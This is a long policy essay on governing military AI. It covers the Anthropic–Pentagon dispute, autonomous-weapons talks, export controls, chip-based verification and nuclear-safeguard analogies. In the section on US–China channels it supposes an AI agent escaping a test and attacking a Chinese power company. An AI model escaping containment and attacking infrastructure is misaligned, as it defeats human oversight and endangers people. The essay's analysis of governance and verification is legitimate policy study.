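The appeals court had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court held that whether the law applies depends on what Anthropic does, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would train Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge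 thought the law also required malicious intent.

The evidence behind that fear was thin. The appeals court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved such problems. The court also relied on evidence that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation, but the California ruling describes an unnamed executive asking about an operation and Amodei assuring the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The appeals court had to decide only whether the fear was reasonable, not whether it was correct.

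The ruling lets the Pentagon ban Claude from work for the Defense Department but does not ban it from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged them to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

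#### The military kept using Claude

The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth announced the ban. Claude was part of Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir runs. Analysts use Maven to look through satellite images and drone footage, and Claude and other language models helped them identify possible targets, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*.

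The six months ended in late August, but the Pentagon did not say it had stopped using Anthropic's products until 5 October. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report, cites several people familiar with the matter who said the military was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former defence official, said the delay showed that such tools "are not just plug and play".

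Replacing Claude took more than seven months. Technical difficulty may not be the only reason, since the California court had suspended some of the orders and the Pentagon was fighting a war. The reports also do not show that the military broke Anthropic's two conditions. A model that suggests targets to human analysts is not necessarily being used for autonomous warfare.

Other parts of the government remained interested in Anthropic's models. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 in December to approved government cyber security teams through Amazon's government cloud, including for work covered by arms export rules.

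#### How much power did Anthropic have?

Anthropic had some bargaining power, but nothing close to a veto, because it could refuse to sign a new contract and the military found it inconvenient to replace Claude. It couldn't change or switch off a model already on military systems. It also couldn't see the military's prompts, so it might never have known if an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance. The court described the usage limits as purely contractual.

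The Pentagon had other suppliers and could threaten much of Anthropic's business. According to an unchallenged estimate submitted as evidence in the California case, the full set of measures would cut the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The Pentagon tried to close a market to a company whose safeguards were stricter than it wanted, using the same kind of leverage that safety regulators use against companies with weak safeguards.

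The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, makes a serious argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can endanger operations even if the supplier means no harm. Soldiers do need to know what their software will do, and voters cannot remove the head of an AI company. But the Pentagon knew about Anthropic's two conditions in advance and could have ended the contract without trying to cut the company off from every defence contractor.

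The Washington ruling could also weaken the first route, because it treats restrictions built into a model as a possible reason to exclude its maker. The more effectively a developer trains civilian safeguards into a model, the easier it may be for a defence ministry to call the model unreliable. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials warn that the ruling could discourage companies from setting safeguards at all.

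However, OpenAI says that its Pentagon contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that look much like those it punished another supplier for requesting. The contracts may differ in who decides whether a use breaks the rules, and Amodei, who runs a competitor, dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". Still, a customer cannot escape a limit by changing suppliers if all the good suppliers insist on it. A law would achieve this more dependably than separate contracts, and OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

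### When governments treat AI as a strategic asset

Military rivalry gives governments a reason to protect their leading AI companies from civilian rules. If a government thinks a company's next model could help decide a war, it will see six months of compulsory testing as a delay that helps the enemy.

The Trump administration makes this argument openly. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan describes a "race to achieve global dominance" with economic and military benefits. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if the United States paused over safety, Americans could be "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Chuck Schumer, the leading Senate Democrat, has also warned that falling behind China in AI would mean falling behind militarily.

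Military competition has affected diplomacy too. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China and the EU endorsed a joint statement on AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the statement did not deal well enough with national security. Both countries apparently considered even a non-binding statement too much of a commitment, or at least not worth the trouble.

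But fear of China does not always outweigh other concerns. The Senate rejected the proposed ban on state AI laws almost unanimously, even though supporters argued that the country needed it to compete with China. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to work on safety. According to fraza.ua's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*, he estimates that American models are usually no more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would be about 12 to 23 per cent of such a lead.

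Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, adds that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic also risks falling behind its domestic competitors. Anthropic's delay shows that a leading developer can slow down without a treaty, but not that others will do the same, and the company can end the delay whenever it likes.

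Chinese leaders combine similar ambitions with more support for regulation. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI and for laws and systems to warn of its risks. Changes to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 support AI development and promise stronger risk monitoring. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. None of this limits the Chinese military, and promoting an international body helps China present itself as more responsible than the United States. Still, these steps contradict the idea that China is simply waiting to exploit any country that regulates.

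The EU is a weaker example of military rivalry loosening civilian AI rules. In February 2025 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the AI race was "far from being over", and that week the Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for AI. In March the Commission named AI among its priorities for European defence. But the EU's stated reasons for easing civilian AI rules have mostly been competitiveness and simpler regulation, and the EU began enforcing its rules for frontier models on schedule.

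**Security exceptions.** A government can accept a civilian rule and later refuse to apply it by citing national security. In December 2022, World Trade Organization panels ruled against steel and aluminium tariffs that the United States had defended on security grounds. The United States rejected the rulings and said it would not let the WTO judge its essential security. In October 2025, China cited national security for new controls on rare earths, including case-by-case approval of exports for AI research with possible military uses. China suspended the controls for a year the next month as part of a truce with the United States.

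If large powers insist on judging their own security needs in a dispute over steel, they will probably do the same for frontier AI, and domestic courts may not stop them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Washington appeals court refused in April to suspend Anthropic's designation, citing in part its reluctance to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

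**Moving a project under state authority.** Since the IAIO proposal leaves out military AI, a government could escape the proposal's rules by taking charge of a company's project. Suppose a civilian regulator tells a company to delay a training run until it has finished its safety tests. The defence ministry could commission the same run, in the same building with the same engineers, and the regulator might lose its authority over it. Civilian rules would apply again if the company later sold the model to hospitals, but by then the company would already have trained the model and learned from it.

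The US Department of Energy similarly long argued that the civilian law on hazardous waste did not cover its nuclear weapons plants. In 1984 a federal court ruled that the law did cover the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which had released large amounts of mercury into a local creek. Government control had let the plant avoid rules that a private factory would have had to follow, and the damage mostly affected people living nearby.

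No government has publicly moved a frontier AI project to escape civilian rules. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act came closest, but it concerned limits in a contract, not a safety law. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to use AI in science, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Although its official purpose is research, the programme shows that the United States can organise AI work through the state. For now companies have little need to move their projects because American civilian rules are so light, but they would have more reason to do so if the rules became stricter.

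### Is it really a race?

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that governments are weakening safety rules because they misleadingly describe AI competition as a race. Unlike the race to the moon, military AI competition has no finish line, because a country that gains an advantage this year still has to compete next year. In their view, a country could only win permanently by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to develop AI, or threatening it with annihilation.

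They also argue that ideas in AI spread too quickly for a lead to last. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining much about how it worked. The model's success was enough to show competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Companies can also train a model on a competitor's answers. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

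Arbel and Tokson, like Abiri, conclude that governments gain little by weakening safety rules. Governments that act as if they are in a race could also create one, by setting off a security dilemma. Arbel and Tokson warn that a nuclear power might even attack first if it thought its rival was close to an overwhelming weapon.

People who think the military stakes are real reply that a temporary lead may be enough. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with better sensors and precision weapons defeated a large Iraqi army and lost few soldiers. Getting the same technology a year later would not have helped Iraq. In January 2025 Amodei argued that a short lead might become permanent if AI could help build better AI systems.

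Arbel and Tokson doubt this last possibility because better algorithms would still need chips and electricity, and a rival could begin the same process once its own systems were good enough. But they accept that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, since both depend on manufacturing skills that are hard to copy.

The lack of a finish line is a fairly weak argument about war, because armies fight with what they have when the war begins. Missile design has no finish line either. The argument about leaked ideas is better, but it applies more to models than to armed forces. The Pentagon needed months to remove one model from its systems, so a rival that copied a model might also need months or years to use it well.

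The disagreement matters most for rules that cause long delays. Even someone who believes in the race could support a two-week safety test, but whether a two-year pause is wise depends heavily on what a rival would do in that time. Governments often use the race to argue against both kinds of rule.

### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, citing Chinese military modernisation as a main reason. The previous month Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that in some technologies the United States should maintain "as large of a lead as possible".

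Like an air safety ban, these controls restrict access to a market, but access depends mainly on where the buyer is and whether it might help the Chinese military. Mexico recovered its full access to American routes by improving its regulator. A Chinese company cannot gain unrestricted access to Nvidia's best chips by testing its models more carefully, and an American company can buy them even if its testing is poor, so the controls create almost no incentive for better safety.

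President Trump has also used the controls in trade bargaining:

- In April 2025 his administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier restrictions, without a licence.
- In August it agreed to grant licences if Nvidia paid the government 15 per cent of the revenue.
- In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, for a 25 per cent share.

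A payment to the US Treasury does not make a Chinese military model less dangerous. There may be sensible reasons to sell the chips, such as keeping Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but those reasons are also about competing with China.

Export controls can still help safety indirectly, because a country with a comfortable lead can use some of it for testing. Amodei has long supported strict controls. But the lead only helps if someone uses it that way, and the controls don't require American developers to slow down. A government that is proud of its lead may treat every delay as a waste.

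Export controls on chips can make access conditional on safety for some countries while excluding others outright. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule, which Trump withdrew, offered some foreign data centre operators easier access to chips if they met security requirements. Companies in India or the United Arab Emirates could qualify, but the rule kept China out regardless of what Chinese companies did.

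Ariga describes the wider American policy as keeping rivals out while drawing allies further in. A 2025 executive order set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from cloud services to applications. Allies that buy them will depend on American updates and support. That dependence could give the United States strong leverage, which it could use to enforce safety standards or to make an ally drop a safety rule that American companies dislike.

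Restricting China's access to chips for competitive reasons also makes such restrictions less useful for enforcing safety rules later. China created a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry in 2024, and in 2025 its authorities discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. Once a Chinese data centre switches to domestic chips, an international safety body can no longer threaten to cut off its supply.

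## What has been tried or proposed for military AI instead?

Diplomats working on military AI have mostly sought promises from governments rather than trade penalties. They have focused mainly on autonomous weapons, which countries have discussed in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty.

### The Geneva talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Members add rules in separate protocols, and existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The 128 members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a protocol, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

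The consensus rule has not always prevented a ban. In 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, even though several countries were developing them. The United States, Russia and China later joined the protocol banning them. But armies had other ways to disable a soldier, and they could keep using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. They would lose much more by giving up autonomous weapons.

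A group of government experts spent three years on possible rules for autonomous weapons and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a United Nations meeting. The experts agreed on elements of an instrument but not on whether it should be binding. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross said the draft was already a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty.

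The need for consensus also weakened the text. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending a UN draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. The requirement would have applied to current practice, since armies already use AI to identify targets.

The convention's members met from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do next. The positions below come mainly from RBC-Ukraine, which relays reporting by The Guardian.

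| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Wanted a treaty within a year | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama |
| Supported a new protocol or were willing to | Several European and NATO countries, Ukraine, China, Iran |
| Preferred a non-binding agreement | Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey |
| Opposed binding rules | Russia, the United States, Israel |

Israel is in the last row because Africanews names it among the opponents, along with the United States and Russia. About 100 countries wanted new rules.

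China's support may mean less than it seems to. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) counted China among 40 countries calling for new law, but noted that China wanted the law to cover only the use of the weapons. Such a treaty would let China develop and stockpile them. Supporting a treaty also carries little risk for China as long as it can rely on Russia and the United States to block it.

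Russia and the United States opposed binding rules in different ways. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation deliberately dragged out the talks, while the Americans looked for a statement that everyone could accept. Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

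In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president said some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate. Members instead told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The group can recommend that the instrument become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but nobody has promised that it will.

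This is more than the previous review conference achieved. In 2021 members agreed only to hold ten days of talks the following year to consider proposals. The expert group now has two years and must produce a text. But the same countries can block that text in 2028 under the same rule, and even a binding protocol would apply only to countries that joined it.

Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate among themselves, as other governments did to ban antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Human Rights Watch has recommended this since 2021. The mine ban helped cut the number of countries making these mines from more than 50 to about a dozen. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that neither treaty included the major powers. Countries can also leave when they feel threatened. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania,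 Finland and Poland left the mine ban treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would also leave out most military AI. It would cover a drone that chooses and attacks a target by itself, but probably not software that gives an analyst a list of a hundred targets to approve. It would not affect AI for logistics, espionage or hacking either.

### The vote in New York

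In October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

The newspaper calls this a General Assembly vote, but the Red Cross, in a statement quoted by Anews, places it in the Assembly's First Committee. Every UN member has a seat on that committee, which debates disarmament and sends its resolutions to the full Assembly for a final vote, usually in early December. The vote totals can change a little between the two stages.

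| Resolution on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Full Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Full Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The 2024 figures are from Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, and the 2025 figures are from the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

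The United States has moved towards open opposition. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution, and the United States was not among the abstainers listed by Human Rights Watch (2024). That resolution asked only for informal consultations, so a country could have supported it and still opposed the stronger text of 2026. But American policy had also changed by December 2025, when the United States voted against a separate resolution that only arranged informal exchanges on military AI. It passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

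General Assembly resolutions on disarmament do not bind states. The 163 votes show that most governments want negotiations, but the votes cannot make Russia or the United States take part.

### Voluntary principles

Governments that dislike treaties have sometimes signed principles instead. In 2023 the Netherlands started the REAIM summits on responsible military AI. The first summit and the second, held in South Korea in 2024, each produced a document that about 60 countries endorsed.

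More than 80 countries sent delegations to the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. According to Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, only 35 endorsed its document, *Pathways to Action*, and the United States and China did not. Both countries had sent much smaller delegations than in 2024. The United States had endorsed the documents from both earlier summits, while China had declined to endorse the 2024 one.

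Horowitz and Kahn blame the fall in support for these documents on wider political divisions, especially between the United States and Europe. A country unsure of its relationship with Washington may not want to sign a statement that Washington could oppose. The documents' content does not explain the fall, because they mostly contain commitments that few governments would openly reject, such as using AI in line with humanitarian law.

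At the first REAIM summit, the United States also launched its own political declaration on military AI, which more than 50 countries later endorsed. Countries that endorse it say they will review new weapons for legality, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses, train operators, test systems for clearly defined tasks, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

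The declaration's present status is unclear. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that REAIM take over training and advice "previously done" under it, which implies that this work has at least slowed. Because the declaration is non-binding, it can lapse without anyone withdrawing from it. Its call for careful testing also fits badly with the Pentagon's hurry to field new models.

Horowitz and Kahn want medium-sized powers to continue the summits without waiting for the United States and China. They argue that armies want to learn how to use AI safely and that countries could share what works, such as methods for testing a system before deployment. That could prevent accidents in dozens of armed forces, but it would do little about the rivalry between the United States and China, which did not sign.

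### Washington and Beijing

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up anything it was known to want, and neither can check the other's launch procedures. The statement may still be useful, because an official who wanted to automate launches would have to explain why the country was going back on its word.

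Governments have found it harder to put the same idea into a UN resolution. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over the command and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. Britain and France had also promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so they did not object to the basic principle, but the resolution went further than their promises. It covered command and communications systems, which include much more than the decision to launch, and it treated human control as a temporary measure until all nuclear weapons are gone.

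On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Xi and President Trump, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the next exchange was due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

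American officials in Geneva said that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons when they met at the APEC summit, RBC-Ukraine reports. The United States nonetheless continued to oppose a binding treaty.

An incident channel can help even if neither side trusts the other. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials see an attack coming from American servers and have to decide whether it is deliberate. They could learn from a quick call what the agent is and how to stop it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled.

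A communication channel helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel also does not limit the weapons themselves.

### Four ways to govern military AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues think that only four arrangements could govern AI in states' military sectors.

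| Arrangement | Closest precedent | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation with norms of use | The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The leading AI states, though one dominant supplier can start alone |
| Intrusive monitoring | None that constrained major powers, in their view | Every major power |
| International monopoly | A 1946 plan for atomic energy, which failed | The states that control the essential inputs |
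| Hegemony | The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 | Nobody except the leader |

#### Non-proliferation with norms of use

Under one proposal, a few states would keep the most powerful AI and stop it from spreading. They would agree on how to use it, for example by promising not to let it launch nuclear weapons. They would also compensate everyone else, perhaps by letting them use powerful models over the internet without receiving copies.

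This arrangement requires relatively little inspection, because it is easier to track goods crossing a border than to find out what happens inside another country's laboratories. A missed violation also matters less, because the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power much less than the first did. Powerful states like the arrangement because it preserves their advantage.

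Emery-Xu and colleagues expect three problems. First, companies and governments want to sell the technology to excluded countries, especially when the danger seems remote. After the Cold War, for example, Western countries replaced their strict export control system with a weaker one, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Second, powerful states tend to make exceptions for their friends. Third, countries can hide what they are doing, as South Africa did when it built nuclear weapons.

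The arrangement also does not stop its members from racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the arrangement is enough only if the danger levels off as the technology improves. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose each state that develops powerful military AI has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year. With ten such states, the chance of at least one disaster in 20 years is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. Limiting the technology to two states cuts this to 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, still about 55 per cent. If each state's risk starts at 2 per cent and then halves every year, the chance that the two ever cause a disaster is only about 8 per cent.

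#### Intrusive monitoring

Under one proposed arrangement, every country would accept limits on developing AI and let others check that it complies. States could check and punish violators themselves, or set up an international agency with the power to stop a large training run.

Simple limits are easier to check than limits that depend on a model's purpose. An agency could enforce a ban on all training above a certain size by looking for very large computing projects. If the rule allowed large medical models but banned large military ones, inspectors would have to work out what each project was for, and every borderline case could become a dispute.

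Governments would also ask what happens if the agreement collapses, since a country that had closed half its data centres would be vulnerable if its rival withdrew with all of its own still running. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a country in the lead will not want to give up its advantage, so such limits may be easiest to agree on before anyone knows who will win.

Limits could make the race worse by keeping rivals level. If one country would otherwise pull far ahead, the rest might give up, and the leader could be careful without losing its lead. Limits would keep several countries close to a breakthrough, each with a reason to cheat.

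Emery-Xu and colleagues see promise in systems that would require digital keys from several countries before a large training run could start. The United States and China could then block each other's runs without seeing the details. But each country would have to study the system closely before trusting it, and that knowledge could help it sabotage the other's computers.

#### An international monopoly

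In 1946 an American government committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal considered how to control atomic energy. It concluded that inspections alone could not keep countries safe, because a country allowed to mine uranium and run its own plants would always be close to a bomb. The committee proposed that an international authority own the mines and the dangerous plants.

Inspectors would then not have to guess at a country's intentions, because running a uranium mine would itself be a violation. An AI version might give one international body all the largest clusters of advanced chips, so that any other cluster of that size would break the rules.

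The body could also deter rivals by staying far ahead of them. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States and the EU might together build a lead so large that other great powers would see no point in competing. That would require less consent, but China would probably see it as a hostile alliance.

The 1946 plan failed when the Soviet Union rejected it, after the United States had revised it to include punishments that no country could veto. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. An AI monopoly would face the same distrust, because whoever gained control of the body running it would have enormous power. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest putting the body's data centres where every major power could attack them, so that each could shut it down. This safeguard is alarming because a country might also attack the data centres during an unrelated crisis.

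A monopoly on the most advanced AI would not be enough if less advanced systems could help people build biological weapons. The body would still have to monitor the rest of the world.

#### Hegemony

One state might get so far ahead in AI that it could decide how everyone else used it, without needing a treaty. This could happen because larger AI projects produce more for the money, because better AI helps to build better AI, or because a state uses a temporary lead to stop its rivals from catching up.

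Emery-Xu and colleagues think hegemony may well happen, though they do not recommend it. They note that the United States could perhaps have dominated the world when it alone had nuclear weapons, and that another leading country might show less restraint. Other countries would have no protection if the leading country's government became more aggressive or its AI went wrong.

The attempt could also start a war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state close to dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage its AI projects, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later by bombing data centres. They hope this threat will make everyone hold back, but the leading state might instead hide its data centres or move faster.

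Emery-Xu and colleagues consider non-proliferation the most feasible of the four, though they say it is too early to know which would work best. Its great political advantage is that it requires little of the leading powers. For the same reason, it might not slow the competition between the United States and China, even if it reduced the number of armies with the most powerful AI.

### What inspectors could learn from chips

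Any agreement that limits advanced AI would probably involve monitoring chips. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one method:

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that nobody can secretly collect thousands of them.
2. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is training.
3. The developer later gives an inspector a record of how it trained the model.
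4. The inspector repeats small parts of the training and checks that the results match the fingerprints.

If the results don't match, the developer has either made a mistake or lied about what its chips were doing. The inspector needs only samples and can check them at a site both sides trust.

More recent work combines several methods so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and human sources such as whistleblowers. Baker's team thinks states could eventually check whether projects that use thousands of advanced chips follow agreed rules, but much of the equipment does not exist yet or has not faced a serious attempt to defeat it.

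Chip tracking is the most developed part. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that could help customers confirm which country their chips were in. The software could expose a smuggled chip, but it could not show whether an army was using a chip in an approved location.

Countries also have to trust the monitoring technology. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips contained a way to track them or shut them down, which Nvidia denied. If China will not trust an American chip in an ordinary data centre, it is unlikely to accept American monitoring devices in a military one.

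Chip monitoring works best for very large training runs. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 Nvidia H100s about a month, assuming they reach 40 per cent of their maximum speed. A model that recognises vehicles from a drone might need only around 10²⁰ operations, which a single H100 could perform in about three days, so an agreement on large runs would not cover it.

It is also hard to tell what a finished model is doing. Suppose a data centre uses 99,000 chips to answer questions from businesses and 1,000 to answer questions from an intelligence agency. The calculations are nearly the same, so measurements of power use or network traffic would do little to distinguish them. An inspector could tell them apart by reading the questions, but no intelligence agency would allow that.

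Chip monitoring could support an agreement that nobody, including armies, trains a model above a certain size. It could also show that a country was building far more computing power than it had declared. But inspectors could not use it to confirm that an army had kept a human in charge of its drones, and they would learn little from it about models finished before the agreement began.

### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

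The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the IAEA conducts inspections, called safeguards, to detect any diversion of their civilian nuclear material to weapons.

Inspectors work somewhat like accountants. If a plant receives 1,000 kilograms of material and its operators can show them only 980, they want to know where the other 20 went. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. For plutonium ready for use in a weapon, it aims to detect a loss within about a month, because a country might be able to make a bomb from it in that time.

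Similar accounting could work for chips, since a chip that moves to a secret military site is missing from its old one. But an army can rent time on chips without moving them, so inspectors would still find them in the right place. Accounting does not work at all for models, because copying a model to a military computer leaves the original where it was.

Nuclear safeguards, which are meant to stop countries from diverting nuclear material to weapons, also exempt some military activity. The standard agreement lets a country withdraw material from inspection for a military purpose other than weapons, such as powering submarines. Australia and Brazil, which both want nuclear-powered submarines, have been negotiating with the IAEA over how this would work.

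The five recognised powers let the agency inspect some of their civilian sites, but their arsenals remain outside the system. In return, they promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Many other members think the five have not kept that promise. The treaty's latest review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*. The previous two also failed.

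Inspections do not guarantee a country's safety either. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that the IAEA had been inspecting. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and some Iranian officials accused it of preparing the way for the attack. The IAEA's board had just found Iran in breach of its obligations, but other governments may still remember the episode when someone proposes inspecting their data centres.

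Safeguards have still helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. Under a direct copy for AI, inspectors would check that civilian data centres in countries such as Brazil and South Korea were not secretly training powerful military models, while the American and Chinese armed forces continued to develop their own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that smaller countries accepted this inequality partly because the nuclear powers promised to protect them. Horowitz and Kahn describe even the United States' NATO partners as uncertain about where they stand with Washington, so the United States would find it harder to offer the same bargain for AI now.
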